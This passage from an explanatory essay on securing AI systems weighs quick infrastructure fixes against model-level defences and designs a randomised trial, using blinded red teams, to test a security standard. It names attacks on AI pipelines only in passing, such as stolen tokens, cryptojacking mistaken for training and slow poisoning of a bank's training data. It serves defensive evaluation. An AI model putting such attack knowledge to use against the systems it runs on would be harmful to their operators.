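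Ordinary security measures that work elsewhere don't work for every AI system, though. Multi-factor authentication protects people's logins, but the attacker in the second LiteLLM case avoided GitHub's identity check by using a stolen token. Ordinary monitoring can also misclassify cryptocurrency mining as training.

Waiting for a trial also leaves systems exposed. A trial might take two years, and the operators of open Ray clusters needed a firewall immediately. Closing a public dashboard takes little work, is easy to reverse and is unlikely to make the model worse.

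This argument is much weaker for defences that change the model itself. Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, and certified defences can take several orders of magnitude longer to train. The Landseer experiments showed that one defence may also weaken another. It makes sense for the bank to adopt access controls, updates and backups straight away, but to test changes to the model on its own payments before relying on them.

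### What a proper test would measure

Researchers could randomly choose which companies receive help to follow a standard, then compare them with the rest. Random selection matters because companies that volunteer to follow a standard probably have better security already. The remaining companies could receive the same help a year later.

Testing the guidance by counting real attacks would require a very large trial. Suppose that 2% of companies suffer a serious attack on an AI system each year and that following the standard halves that rate. Researchers would need about 2,300 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They would also miss any attack that the companies failed to notice, and companies with better monitoring might report more attacks because they noticed more.

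The trial could be much smaller if it used a red team (authorised attackers) to test each company's defences. If the red team could break into 60% of the ordinary companies but only 30% of those following the standard, about 40 companies in each group would be enough. Martinez del Rincon and colleagues recommend red teams, industrial testbeds and digital twins (detailed simulations of real systems) because these come closer to real conditions than ordinary laboratory tests do.

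The red team shouldn't know which group a company is in, and should be free to change its methods when a defence blocks it. It should target the whole system, including the release pipeline, the servers and the logs, and use some attacks that appeared after the standard was written. Researchers would record how many attacks succeeded, how long the company took to notice them and how much damage they could have done. They would also need to record which measures each company had actually put in place, so they could tell a measure that failed from one it never adopted.

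The trial should also measure side effects, because the bank may reasonably decide against a protected fraud detector that stops more attacks but blocks twice as many honest customers. It would have to last long enough for the model to be retrained several times, because a week-long red-team exercise can't test whether the bank would notice a gang poisoning its data over several months.
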